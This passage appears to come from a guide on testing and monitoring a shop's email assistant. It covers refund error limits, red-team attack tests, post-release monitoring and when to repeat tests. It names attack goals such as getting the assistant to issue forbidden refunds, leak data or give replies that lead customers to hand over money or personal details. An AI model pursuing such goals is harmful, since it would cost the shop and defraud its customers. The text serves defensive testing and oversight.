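The 0.1% limit allows about two improper refunds a week in ordinary use, a loss of at most £200. The shop's test on 10,000 old emails found two improper refunds. At 95% confidence, the true rate is below about 0.063%, so the assistant meets the limit. This result does not apply to the rows about attackers.

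Listing the failures also shows that the attack tests cover forbidden refunds and leaked data but not false advice. The action limits don't prevent false advice either, so the shop gives the outside seller's testers a second goal, which is to elicit a reply that could lead a customer to hand over money or personal details. The budget and the pass mark of no breaches stay the same.

After release, the shop records the number of emails, the refunds staff overturn and the requests the tools deny for each version. Denied requests deserve particular attention because each one may be a model failure that caused no loss. Email volume can also help reveal an attack, since an attacker who used the full allowance of 200 emails in a week would account for a tenth of the assistant's normal traffic. If a critical failure occurs, staff take over refunds and replies until somebody has found and fixed the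 cause and repeated the relevant tests.

Which tests to repeat depends on what has changed:

| Change | Ordinary tests | Attack tests | Action-limit tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| New model, or a new fallback model | Repeat | Repeat | Still valid |
| New system prompt, help articles or filters | Repeat | Repeat | Still valid |
| New tool, or new checks in an existing tool | Repeat | Repeat | Repeat |
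| Customers start writing in another language | Repeat | Repeat | Still valid |
| Higher refund limit | Repeat | Repeat with a larger budget | Repeat |
| Somebody publishes a better attack | Still valid | Repeat | Still valid |

Most of these rows follow Pan and colleagues' rule that evidence lapses when the system or its conditions change. The last row applies only to security, where a better attack can make the shop's results out of date even if its software, customers and policies stay the same. The supplier may also change a hosted model without the shop noticing. The shop should therefore set its attack test results to expire after a fixed period, perhaps three months, and repeat the tests even if it knows of no change.
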